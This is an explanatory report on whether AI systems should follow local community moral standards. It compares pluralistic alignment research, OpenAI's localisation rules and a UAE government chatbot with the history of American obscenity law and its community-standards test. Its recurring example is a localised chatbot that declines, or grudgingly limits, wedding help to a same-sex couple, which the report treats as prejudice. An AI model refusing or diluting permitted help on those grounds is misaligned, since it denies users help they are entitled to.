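# Letting AI systems follow local community standards, and the risk of encoding prejudice

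## What does it mean for an AI system to follow local standards, and who proposes it?

Localisation is the adaptation of an AI system to a particular country or community. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as making a chatbot for Chilean farmers understand Chilean Spanish. More controversially, some AI developers and researchers propose that a system should also take moral judgments from the place it serves, so that local opinion settles what is offensive, what advice is proper and which subjects call for caution. Under this approach, called local deference, a community's standard decides a value question in place of one rule for everyone. A community standard is the level of acceptance or tolerance that somebody attributes to a community as a whole on a moral question, and much depends on who does the attributing.

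Lawyers have more experience with applying community standards than computer scientists do. Under the Miller test, the 1973 American test for obscenity, jurors apply "contemporary community standards". Broadcasting regulators have judged decency by the reactions of an average viewer. AI developers now face a similar choice, but over many more questions and for far more people.

### A wedding under two rules

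Two women tell a chatbot that they are marrying in June and ask for a guest list, an order of ceremony and advice about a grandfather who disapproves. Under a global rule, the chatbot answers them as it would any couple in any country. Under local deference, its answer depends on where they are. The couple will notice no difference in a place where most people accept same-sex marriage. Elsewhere, the chatbot might help but add that some relatives may stay away, steer them towards a quiet dinner with no ceremony, or decline and suggest that they think again.

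People use the phrase "respecting local norms" both for warning the couple and for refusing to help them. A warning about relatives, or about a law that gives the ceremony no legal effect, gives the couple information about their surroundings that they can use as they like. A global rule that left out such warnings would serve them badly. A refusal, however, lets the neighbours' disapproval limit the help the couple can get.

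In a hostile town the couple belong to a minority, which here means a group that others can outvote in the community whose standard applies, regardless of the group's size worldwide. The disapproval they meet may also be prejudice, which is hostility to people, or low regard for them, because of their group, even when those who hold it present it as a moral view.

### How developers adapt a model

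The easiest way to adapt a model to local standards is to give it an instruction specifying which country it serves and how it should behave there. This text is placed before the conversation and is often hidden from the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, calls these texts system messages when OpenAI writes them and developer messages when a business customer does.

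Developers can change the model itself by training it further on local text or by rewarding the answers that local raters prefer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) mentions training on a population's survey answers, and adding a small module that predicts how a group would respond from a handful of examples. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that checks requests or replies and blocks some of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stresses that users deal with a whole product, including monitoring and policy enforcement, not just the model. A user whose request is refused cannot tell which of these layers caused the refusal.

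Before picking a tool, the developer has to decide who counts as the community, which questions its standard will settle, and what overrides that standard.

It can be hard to tell which community a user belongs to. A couple might live in Dubai, plan a ceremony in Lisbon and use an American company's chatbot that runs on servers in another country. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* when they ask which country's law an AI system should obey. Their candidates include the country where the system operates and the countries where its servers, developer, deployer, user or the people it affects are located. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to choose. Lawyers can at least start from an established doctrine, conflict of laws, but no such doctrine exists for manners and morals.

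A developer also has to decide which matters to leave to local standards. It could defer to local opinion on swearing, gifts and forms of address, but keep a single rule everywhere about who gets help. Even a developer that defers on many matters can set a floor of requirements that local norms may not override. So two companies can both advertise a model that "reflects local values" and mean different things.

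### Three forms of pluralism

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues object that this method fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. Studies they cite found that many models lean towards male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. Their own experiments suggested that standard alignment training may make a model's spread of answers less similar to a population's. They define three ways a model could be pluralistic.

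An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it, and designers may add further restrictions, for safety for instance. This seems a fair way to answer a disputed policy question, but it is odd for the two brides, who asked about a guest list. If enough of the population thinks they should not marry, that opinion falls inside the window for any question that touches on the matter. Sorensen and colleagues see a danger of false balance and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has, but in a hostile town that would mean telling the couple how widely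 their neighbours disapprove of the marriage.

Steerable pluralism is closer to what most people mean by a localised model. The developer or user specifies an attribute a, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value, and the model's response M(x, a) has to reflect it faithfully. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, treats cultural alignment as a popular use of this form. Somebody has to decide which attributes a model can be steered to, and Sorensen and colleagues would consider excluding some, such as hate speech. Broad attributes can also lead to stereotypes. A model steered to "the values of this town" needs a single account of those values, which tends to leave out residents who hold other views. The paper acknowledges that members of a population may still disagree with one another after a model has been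 steered to that population.

Under distributional pluralism, a model should be as likely to give a particular answer to a prompt as the reference population G is. If 70 people in 100 would tell the couple to call off the wedding, the model would say so to about 70 couples in 100. This is an absurd way to give advice, but Sorensen and colleagues mainly have other uses in mind, such as piloting surveys and simulating populations. They note that the model will express common opinions more often even when those opinions are harmful, unless the designer also sets limits on what is reasonable.

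*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a later review, keeps the three forms and adds a second question, whether the judgments that define success are those of the whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. It identifies room for Overton pluralism within a group. Such a model would show the couple the range of opinion in their own town, including dissenting views, whereas a steered model would give them a single view for the town. Overton pluralism is also becoming easier to build. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, needed a base model, a set of community-specific models and another model to merge their outputs, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to do the job directly.

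The definitions describe what a model would have to do to follow local standards, but a developer has to look elsewhere for reasons to decide whether it should.

### The case against expecting agreement

One reason for a global rule is the hope that people with enough information, time and freedom from bias will converge on the same values, which an AI system could then follow everywhere. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and decline to build on it, though they do not claim to have refuted it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they write for themselves and not for the company. They compare the axiom to the parallel postulate in geometry, which mathematicians can accept or replace to get different consistent theories, and they argue that a theory without the axiom is more useful for AI.

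Their first argument is the empirical claim that some disagreements do not seem to fade with education, information or time to think. For example, people who all care about fairness still differ over whether it means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and each answer leads to different institutions.

A second argument, from Leibo and colleagues, is that people cannot reliably tell from inside their own culture which of their moral convictions outsiders would also accept. As children, they learned widely shared principles and purely local rules together, and faced the same social punishment for breaking either. A company that writes down "universal" values for its model is therefore likely to include many local ones without noticing.

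Leibo and colleagues add that societies do not need the agreement that the axiom predicts. Drivers with nothing in common can cross a city because they follow the same traffic laws. A litigant may accept a judge's ruling because the process was valid, because the state will enforce it, or out of habit. Courts, legislatures and customs of compromise let people with different values share a society, and trying to establish one correct set of values risks coercing those who do not share it. They want designers to ask how people can live together instead of how to align AI with human values.

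A chatbot that cannot tell whether its user is in a quiet library or a noisy casino has to suit the stricter of the two. Leibo and colleagues blame this for the bland corporate manner of many of today's AI models, and they argue that a more capable model would not fix it as long as a single system had to be acceptable everywhere.

They propose four design principles. Contextual grounding means the system has access to facts about its situation, such as region, social roles and local holidays, which they admit raises a privacy problem. Community customisation lets each community shape the norms of the systems it uses. Continual adaptation means the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval, much as a newcomer does. Under polycentric governance, users, app developers, platforms and regulators each hold part of the authority over what is appropriate.

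Under the principle of community customisation, communities shape the norms "while respecting broader societal constraints". A minority's protection depends almost entirely on that qualification. Leibo and colleagues say that the provider of the base model would keep fundamental safety guardrails. They regard condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes as widely held, though a product of history rather than a timeless truth. But most of what a localised chatbot would have to decide is less extreme than war crimes and more serious than table manners. In one of their own examples, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and they comment that a robust society must often find ways to manage such claims rather than simply reject them. Managing the claim could mean that the couple goes to another shop or that the baker has to serve them, and the framework gives no test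 for choosing between these outcomes.

Another of their examples counts against deferring to local standards. To show that order can rest on coercion, they mention school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, when the federal government overrode the standard of local white majorities. Their second argument also counts against local deference as much as for it. If people cannot tell from the inside which of their rules matter and which are arbitrary, a community cannot reliably tell which of its norms are prejudice, so it has some reason to want an outside check.

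### Tang's proposal: communities that steer their own models

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, focuses more on who decides. In a 2025 guest essay for AI Frontiers, *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang argues that a few people at a few private companies choose the training data, set the objectives and define aligned behaviour for billions of users, who have almost no say. Tang cites research in which GPT models' answers matched people's values less closely in countries culturally further from the United States. Tang expects that as courts, welfare offices and schools adopt such systems, the systems will start to shape what a society accepts as true and whose experience it counts as evidence.

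In a talk, *Communal AI for a Plural World* (2025), Tang complained that laboratories abroad decide which messages and advertisements are acceptable in Taiwan, an arrangement that cannot meet local expectations. Building data centres at home does not solve this. Tang argued in *Reframing Impact Democratization* (2026) that a country has given up "the sovereignty of alignment" if it acquires computing power without local alignment.

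Tang's main evidence is a campaign against fraud in Taiwan. In March 2024, scammers were defrauding people across the country through advertisements with fake videos of celebrities, including Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what should be done. Then 447 people who matched the population in age, education, region and occupation deliberated in groups of ten, looking for proposals that people with different views could find reasonable. Within months, parliament unanimously backed new laws, and according to Tang, the advertisements had disappeared by 2025.

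Tang wants community-scale AI assistants tuned to a community's history, dialect and norms. One proposed training method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, rewards a model for answers that people with opposing views both find reasonable. Representative citizen bodies would oversee the assistants, with open logs of what they do. Civic AI, a website that directs readers to Tang's essay, goes further and describes small local systems that communities can inspect, contest and shut down. Tang says that citizens' assemblies in Taipei and Tainan produced different model specifications in 2023, and that Taiwan's 16 Indigenous nations should also be able to tune models for their own cultures. Tang calls this nested stewardship and contrasts it with national unison.

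This is much more careful than letting a majority decide moral questions. An answer needs support from people who disagree, a sample of citizens has to discuss the question, and a group that the nation outvotes can have its own model. But fraud is an easy case, since hardly anyone among 447 citizens will defend the fraudsters. The brides might find that no answer satisfies both them and their opponents, or that the most widely accepted answer is to have a quiet dinner. Tang also cites Facebook's failure to stop disinformation against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, as proof that a distant company cannot moderate the world. That is fair, but Myanmar's own military ran the disinformation, so the Rohingya needed protection from the country's rulers as well as moderators who understood the country.

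### What OpenAI lets localisation change

OpenAI has gone furthest in turning the idea into a product with published rules. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which it partners with governments and provides their citizens with a ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture" (OpenAI, 2025). It presented the programme as "democratic AI", an alternative to the versions that authoritarian states would build. The programme is still growing, and OpenAI announced a partnership with the government of Chile on 17 November 2026.

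OpenAI published its rules on values in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* on 6 February 2026. The company writes that governments want systems they can build with OpenAI, not just translations, and that a locally relevant system respects local law and reflects "cultural norms and values". A pilot for students in Estonia uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. Under the policy, localisation may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user in that reply what type of information is missing and why. It will also mark anything added.

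OpenAI also sets a minimum standard for every deployment, including government partnerships. Its red lines rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, terrorism or mass-casualty weapons, and for "targeted or scaled exclusion". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that it writes such rules down because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, a reason Leibo and colleagues could accept.

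This policy is specific for a corporate policy, and an outsider could check much of it, but it leaves three openings for prejudice. The first is tone. A reply that gives the brides the same list of venues as anyone else, but omits the congratulations and adds a note on discretion, is factually balanced and still treats them as a problem. The second is the law. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI states that localisation should never override the document's firmer principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Where the law is hostile to a minority, the user gets a notice instead of an answer. An honest notice is still useful, because it tells the user that the information exists and is being withheld for legal reasons.

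The third opening is that the promises on transparency and localisation cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, developers and organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them, subject to its usage policies. Developers can also override some defaults, including objectivity, by explicit instruction. A government that deploys a model through its own offices would still be bound by the red lines, but not by much of the rest.

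### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). Its partner, G42, is an AI conglomerate chaired by the UAE president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. People familiar with the project described adjustments for language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE would like the chatbot to follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI would further train its existing model, since training a new one would cost too much. The details, including possible restrictions on content, were still under discussion.

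OpenAI officials told Albergotti that this version is for government use. Everyone else in the country keeps the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law forbids certain content. In a hypothetical case similar to the brides', Albergotti writes that if a country bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, someone who asks about gay rights there might get a message saying the request violates the law.

The tuned version would follow the political line of the government, which is the client. The government is distinct from the resident population, most of whom are foreign nationals from many countries and religions. According to OpenAI figures reported by Gulf News, around 60 per cent of people in the UAE aged 18 to 24 and half of those aged 25 to 34 use ChatGPT weekly. Leibo and colleagues and Tang use "community" to mean a group whose members know its norms and enforce them among themselves. The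 UAE contains many such communities, Emirati and foreign, and they would not all give the brides the same advice. The monarchy's line may match what some of them think, but nothing in the project, as Albergotti describes it, requires checking whether it does.

A defender can reply that a ministry's chatbot should express the ministry's position, just as its press officer does. That is a good reply for internal use, but it weakens as government offices use AI to deal with the public. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reported agreements in November that cover government services, education, energy and investment. Abu Dhabi's first pilot in machine-readable government covers food imports, where AI assists with regulatory checks and officials make the final decision. Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government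 processing times* (2026) reports that the emirate also plans to make AI agents part of its workforce. A resident who deals with such an agent gets the state's view of what is proper, even if the resident's own community disagrees.

Governments also have suppliers other than OpenAI, so one that dislikes a company's minimum standards can look for another. In July 2026, Inception42 launched Seraj, an Arabic model for government and business that it developed with Microsoft and promotes for its grasp of cultural nuance, as Aletihad reported in *Inception42 launches Seraj to advance Arabic AI for government, enterprise applications* (2026).

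### Why the legal record bears on this, and where the comparison is weak

Judges and regulators have had to answer the questions that these proposals leave open: how large the community is, how to find out what it thinks, and what happens when its standard falls hardest on people it dislikes. They answered them in actual cases, and many of the decisions and dissents are published. There is no comparable record for localised AI. Kolt and colleagues give a further reason to look to law. In democracies, legal rules ideally come from transparent and accountable procedures, unlike a private company's rulebook, and law has developed methods for balancing competing interests. They propose legal compliance as a lower bound for AI behaviour, not as the whole of ethics, and their argument is much weaker where the procedures are neither transparent nor democratic.

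The comparison with an obscenity jury has limits. A jury decides one case. Its members deliberate in private, but the trial is public, the defendant has a lawyer, and a higher court can reverse the result. Jurors also live in the area whose standard they apply, while a model's version of that standard comes from training data and from whoever wrote its instructions. The jury answers a narrow question about a work that already exists, whereas people ask a chatbot about a wide range of subjects, including weddings, illness, children and God.

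A model answers millions of requests in private. If it is wrong about what a town thinks, it can repeat the mistake in every conversation with the town's residents, who have no hearing or appeal in which to challenge it. If two women planning their wedding get a less friendly reply than a man and a woman do, they will not know unless someone compares the replies.

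## How did American obscenity law hand moral judgment to local juries?

American obscenity law began with a rule from an English case, *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), that took no account of what a community thinks. The judges held that material was obscene if it tended "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences". Alan Miller recounts the facts in *The Problem of Obscenity* (2024). Local authorities had seized more than 250 pamphlets in which an anti-Catholic group quoted Catholic theologians, in Latin and English, to further its campaign. The judges found the pamphlets obscene because the second half might put impure thoughts into young minds, whatever the group had intended.

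Under this rule, a court could ban a book for every adult because of the likely effect of a few passages on the most susceptible reader. American judges soon adopted the rule. In *United States v. Bennett* (1879), the judge would not let the defence show the jury other passages from the book.

Learned Hand, a federal trial judge in New York, attacked the rule in *United States v. Kennerley* (1913). He felt bound to apply it and sent the case to a jury, but he doubted that Americans wanted to cut their literature down to "the standard of a child's library". He suggested that "obscene" should mark "the present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame" that the community had reached. A jury could find that point, much as it decides what counts as carelessness in an accident case. Hand wrote that tying thought to "the average conscience of the time" was "perhaps tolerable", but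 tying it to the needs of the least capable was "a fatal policy". So the community standard came into American law as a liberal reform, meant to protect adult readers from a rule designed around children.

The Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Roth v. United States* (1957). A jury had convicted Samuel Roth, a New York bookseller, of mailing an obscene book and obscene advertising. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not cover obscenity. He rejected the *Hicklin* rule as too restrictive and said jurors should instead ask whether, "to the average person, applying contemporary community standards", the dominant theme of the whole work appeals to prurient interest, which he explained as a tendency to excite lustful thoughts.

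Brennan approved the instructions of Roth's trial judge, who had told the jurors that they were the "exclusive judges of what the common conscience of the community is", and that the community included the religious and the irreligious, the educated and the uneducated, men, women and children. Brennan answered the complaint that nobody could know such a standard in advance by saying that the Constitution "does not require impossible standards" and that juries differ over other crimes too. He did not say how large the community was.

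### A national community or a local one

That omission caused years of trouble. *Imagine a Community* (Albert, 2023), a history of the doctrine, cites a count of 13 Supreme Court obscenity cases between 1957 and 1968 that produced 54 separate opinions. The justices watched the disputed films together in the basement. From 1967, they often reversed convictions without explanation when five of them, each using a different test, thought the First Amendment protected the material.

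In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the Supreme Court justices argued about which community's standards should apply. Three Ohio judges had fined Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, $2,500 for showing *Les Amants*, a French film about a bored wife who leaves her family for an archaeologist. The state objected almost entirely to one love scene. Cinemas in about 100 of the larger American cities, including two in Ohio, had shown the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, but no more than two justices signed any one opinion supporting that result. Justice Potter Stewart wrote of hard-core pornography in his concurrence, "I know it when I see it".

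Brennan, joined only by Justice Arthur Goldberg, argued for a national standard. He read Hand's "community" as society at large, whose views change over time but not from county to county. Because free speech is a right under a national constitution, he saw no reason for its limits to vary from town to town. He also argued that a conviction over a film in one town would decide what people in other towns could see. Exhibitors there would hesitate to show the film, because they could find out whether their own town was more tolerant only by risking prosecution.

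Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented. He believed there was no provable national standard, and that because the Supreme Court had been unable to state one, it could hardly expect local courts to "divine" it. He accepted that some communities would ban what others allowed.

Earl Warren's view won in *Miller v. California* (1973), after he had retired. The defendant had mailed five unsolicited brochures containing explicit pictures to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five of the nine justices, set out the three-part test that courts still use. A work is obscene only if it meets all three parts.

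| Part of the Miller test | What the jury decides | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prurient interest | Whether "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest | The local community's |
| Patent offensiveness | Whether the work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines | The local community's for what is offensive; state law for which conduct counts |
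| Serious value | Whether the work as a whole lacks "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value" | Not the local community's |

Burger called prurient interest and patent offensiveness questions of fact, and thought the country "too big and too diverse" for a single answer. He saw no constitutional reason why residents of Maine or Mississippi should have to put up with displays that Las Vegas or New York tolerated. In reply to Brennan's point about sellers, he argued that a national standard also suppresses material, because anything acceptable in Las Vegas but not by the national average would become unavailable there.

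The reply is good, but it fits the facts of the case badly. The jury in *Miller* had applied statewide California standards, and the justices found that local enough. California then had about 20 million people, living in San Francisco and Hollywood as well as in conservative suburbs and farm towns. Like a national average, a single average for all of them hides much of the diversity that Burger wanted to protect.

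### What jurors are told

A year later, in *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Court explained how jurors should determine the community standard. They may draw on their own knowledge of the views of the average person in the "community or vicinage" they come from. The judge need not tell them that community's exact boundaries, and the prosecution need not call an expert. Courts have accepted communities as large as Texas and as small as a three-county region, according to Steiner (2009) in MTSU's *First Amendment Encyclopedia*.

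In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the Court excluded children from the community whose standards jurors apply. The jury instructions in *Roth* had included them. Alan Miller notes that the Court feared jurors who counted children might ban material that the Constitution protects. An average that includes children is stricter than an average of adults, so counting them would have brought back *Hicklin*'s concern with young readers. The community still includes all adults, from the prudish to the unshockable. Burger had explained in *Miller* that jurors consider the average person so that neither extreme sets the rule.

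A juror therefore has to picture the adults of an area that the judge may not have defined, set aside any personal reaction, estimate what the average adult would accept, and compare the work with that estimate. None of this appears in the verdict, which is only "guilty" or "not guilty". Grimmelmann's *Postmodern Community Standards* compares this to early English criminal law, in which, according to the historian S.F.C. Milsom, bare verdicts hid the facts that judges needed to develop the law. After *Miller*, juries went on convicting people, but a bookseller could not learn the community's standard from a conviction.

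Steiner quotes two First Amendment lawyers who knew of films that one jury found obscene and another did not, in the same courthouse, before the same judge and within weeks of each other. The juries may have estimated the same community standard differently, or they may have voted their own tastes. Surveys of what communities tolerate offer some check on jurors' guesses, but *Hamling* allows a jury to convict without survey evidence.

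### What the Supreme Court kept from the jury

*Miller* limited the role of local opinion. It restricted prosecutions to "hard core" sexual conduct that a state had defined beforehand, and it relied on appeals courts to review constitutional claims independently.

The Supreme Court soon had to use that power. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), it unanimously overturned the conviction of Billy Jenkins, a cinema manager in Albany, Georgia, for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film that had played across the country. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that juries do not have unlimited discretion to decide what is patently offensive. The justices had watched the film, and they held that nudity alone does not make a work obscene. The Court thus enforced what this report calls a floor. Even if everyone in Albany found the film offensive, it could not be obscene, because it did not show the kind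 of conduct that *Miller* allows a state to punish.

Burger wrote in *Miller* that the First Amendment protects works of serious value whether or not a majority approves of their ideas. Some trial judges still told jurors to judge value by community standards. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), a case against two attendants arrested at an adult bookshop in Rockford, the jury was told to judge value as ordinary adults in Illinois would. The Supreme Court held that jurors should instead ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, since its value does not depend on how much acceptance it has won locally. The Court sent the case back for Illinois judges to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

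Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that reasonable people disagree about the value of a work. This is a serious weakness in the *Pope* rule, because a juror who thinks of the neighbours as reasonable people, as most jurors probably do, can easily end up applying local opinion. The *Jenkins* limit is firmer because it depends on what is on the screen, which an appeal court can check.

In *Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985), the Court narrowed the offence further by holding that prurient interest means a "shameful or morbid" interest in sex and does not include "normal, healthy sexual desires". This protects works that appeal to the majority's own desires, but it leaves room for prejudice because somebody has to decide which desires are healthy. Albert argues that the definition brings the majority's bias into the test. The prosecutions of gay and Black works help to assess this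 objection.

### Publishers who reach everywhere

Burger's reply to Brennan assumed that sellers could choose where to sell. A mail-order dealer who feared a jury in Maine could refuse orders from Maine. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to telephones in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), a case about recorded sexual messages that anyone in the country could call. The Court said Sable could respect different local standards by hiring operators to find out where callers were, or by arranging with the telephone company to block some areas, and that Sable would have to bear the cost.

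Robert and Carleen Thomas ran a computer bulletin board from their home in Milpitas, California, where paying members could download sexual images. A postal inspector in Memphis joined under a false name and downloaded some. A Tennessee jury then convicted the couple by local standards. They argued that the relevant community was the people who met online. In *United States v. Thomas* (1996), a federal appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the convictions. The couple screened applicants before giving them passwords, so they knew where their members lived and could have turned away people in stricter places.

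Website owners of the time had no such control over their readers. Suppose that three towns tolerate material up to levels 3, 5 and 7 on some scale of explicitness. A dealer who can choose customers sends each town what it accepts. A national standard set at the average, 5, deprives the most tolerant town of some material and exposes the strictest to more than it wants, as Burger complained. But a publisher who reaches all three towns at once, and can face prosecution in any of them, is safe only at level 3 or below, so local standards produce a national rule set by the strictest town.

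A federal appeal court relied on this reasoning when it blocked the Child Online Protection Act, a 1998 law against commercial websites that made material "harmful to minors" available to children. The law used community standards to define such material, and the court thought every web publisher would have to meet the standards of the most restrictive community. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), but held only that relying on community standards did not by itself make the law unconstitutional.

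The justices split badly over the reasons. Sandra Day O'Connor and Stephen Breyer favoured a national standard for the internet, and Breyer warned that "the most puritan of communities" could otherwise exercise a "heckler's Internet veto" over everyone else. Stevens, dissenting, thought the internet had turned community standards, which had protected speech, into a means of suppressing it.

Lower courts have since read *Ashcroft* in opposite ways. In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), a case about two men who sent pornographic spam, the appeal court for the western states held that jurors must apply a national standard to obscenity on the internet, including email. It still upheld the convictions because the trial judge's failure to tell jurors this was not serious enough to reverse them. A year later, in *United States v. Little*, the appeal court that covers Florida refused to follow *Kilbride*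 and let jurors apply the standards of one part of Florida. The Supreme Court has never settled the conflict. Albert thinks the *Kilbride* court probably misread *Ashcroft*.

A national standard would stop prosecutors from choosing a district for its conservative jurors. In the prosecution of Extreme Associates, a Los Angeles film company, federal agents bought films online from Pittsburgh so that the government could bring the case in western Pennsylvania. Steiner describes this as a routine search for conservative places to prosecute. Adams (2012), in *An Objective Approach to Obscenity in the Digital Age*, agrees that a national standard would end this abuse, but points out that jurors would still have to guess what the whole country accepts. He would have courts look for objective evidence of what society accepts, as they do when they decide whether a punishment is cruel and unusual.

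A chatbot company is in some ways more like the Thomases than like a website owner in 2002, because it can usually estimate which country a user is in and often knows more from the user's account. It could therefore apply a different standard in each place. That would spare tolerant communities from having to follow the strictest community's rules, but it wouldn't help people in the strict community who disagree with them.

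Private companies have taken over much of the policing of obscenity. Federal prosecutors have brought few cases over pornography made by and for consenting adults since the Obama administration wound down the Justice Department's obscenity task force, whose last case ended in 2014. Albert reports that card networks and payment processors now tell pornography sites which words and acts they may sell. Mastercard's rules prohibit images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", phrases close to those of the Miller test, but do not mention any community. The same standard therefore covers many countries, and juries and courts have no role in applying or explaining it.

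### The proposal to drop the community standard

Senator Mike Lee of Utah wants to remove community standards from the federal definition of obscenity. He argues, in his office's summary of the *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2022), that nobody can say which community's standards apply on the internet. According to his office's *Lee Bill Establishes Obscenity Definition Across States* (2025), the version he introduced in May 2025 would make it easier to prosecute people who send obscene material across state lines.

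The 2025 bill's definition of obscenity in pictures and films keeps prurient interest and the exception for serious value, but leaves out the average person and the community. Instead of proving that a work is patently offensive, a prosecutor would have to show that it depicts sexual acts, sexual contact or lewd nudity with "the objective intent to arouse, titillate, or gratify". Brennan had wanted a national community to judge such works, but Lee's definition refers to no community at all, so a picture could be obscene even if most Americans, and most people in the defendant's town, would tolerate it. Congress cannot narrow the First Amendment by statute, so defendants could still argue that the Constitution entitles them to the Miller test.

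Some people who share Lee's aim think the existing test is good enough. In *It's Time to Enforce Laws Against Pornography*, Yenor and Pirc (2026) blame prosecutors' lack of will and point to the convictions that the Justice Department's task force won after 2005. The task force's record is some evidence that juries will convict under *Miller*, but weaker evidence than it seems if prosecutors carefully chose where to try the cases.

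Lee's bill has made little progress. Congress Docket's record of the *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* shows no action on an earlier version, from June 2024, after it went to a committee. In 2026, LegiList's page on the Act still listed the Senate bill's referral to the Commerce Committee, on 8 May 2025, as its latest action. The House version was also in committee, and PolicySoup's page on the Act listed no activity on it. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

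## Can jurors or AI models find out what a community thinks?

A juror in an obscenity trial has to estimate what the average local adult would accept, and *Hamling* lets the juror do so from personal knowledge alone. Fix (2016), in *A Universal Standard for Obscenity?*, points out that this procedure rests on large assumptions. The area has to contain a single community. Its members have to agree, or a randomly chosen jury has to be able to work out one standard that represents their different views. Jurors also have to apply that standard even when they disagree with it. An AI system that follows local standards depends on much the same assumptions, including the last, because training gives a model its own leanings.

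Defendants cannot easily check whether their jurors know the community's standards. In *Smith v. United States* (1977), a man charged in Iowa with mailing obscene material wanted to ask prospective jurors what they knew about local standards on sex and nudity. The trial judge refused, according to FindLaw. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, reasoning that the question would be no more useful than asking jurors what "reasonableness" means.

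### People guess from their own views

Scott, Eitle and Skovron (1990), in *Obscenity and the Law*, asked a random sample of adults whether their communities tolerated the average adult seeing films, video cassettes and magazines that showed nudity and sex. The study also measured each person's own standard, which was the best predictor of what that person thought the community's standard was.

This doesn't prove that people guessed badly, because a resident's own opinion is some evidence of what the town thinks. But two jurors with opposite tastes who judge the town by their own opinions will reach opposite conclusions about it, and at least one of them must be wrong.

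Jurors who guess a community's views from their own are most often wrong when the community is closely divided, which is also when a dispute is most likely. Suppose that twelve randomly chosen jurors each assume that most people agree with them. If 70 per cent of the town tolerates a film, there is about a 4 per cent chance that seven or more of the jurors will start out believing that most of the town does not. If 55 per cent tolerate it, the chance rises to about 26 per cent. Discussion may help, but the jurors would still be pooling only twelve opinions.

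Fix surveyed students in introductory politics courses at Georgia State University in Atlanta. About 399 of the 431 students in the survey answered his questions. They rated six kinds of sexual image from 1 (very inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate), first for their own viewing. Fix then randomly assigned them to rate the same images either for adults in the general population or for "a relevant educational context". Students' personal ratings correlated at 0.75 with their ratings for adults in general and at 0.56 with their ratings for education, where 1 would be a perfect match.

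The 0.75 figure is weaker evidence about jurors than it looks, because Fix asked what is appropriate for adults, not what the community believes. A student who thinks pornography is wrong for everybody will give similar answers to both of Fix's questions, even if they know their neighbours disagree. Scott and colleagues asked a question closer to the one jurors must answer.

Fix's survey is better evidence on whether a community standard exists. He counted a consensus if 75 per cent of students' ratings fell on the same side of the scale, and also tried a threshold of 65 per cent. When students rated images for adults in general, no kind of image reached even 55 per cent on either side.

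The wording of the question also changed how differently students treated images of men and of women. The average ratings were:

| Image | For oneself | In education | For adults in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women having sex | 3.20 | 3.13 | 3.62 |
| Two men having sex | 2.36 | 2.66 | 3.41 |
| Gap | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Nude woman | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.71 |
| Nude man | 2.98 | 3.69 | 3.56 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

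The gap between students' ratings of the two same-sex images was four times as large when they answered for themselves as when they answered for adults in general. Not all of the larger gap is prejudice. People asked about their own viewing may report what they would rather not look at, and students also rated a nude man below a nude woman. But a juror who relies on a private reaction, when the task is to consider what adults may see, brings that distaste into the verdict. The same could happen when an AI company asks local raters whether a reply is "appropriate" without saying for whom.

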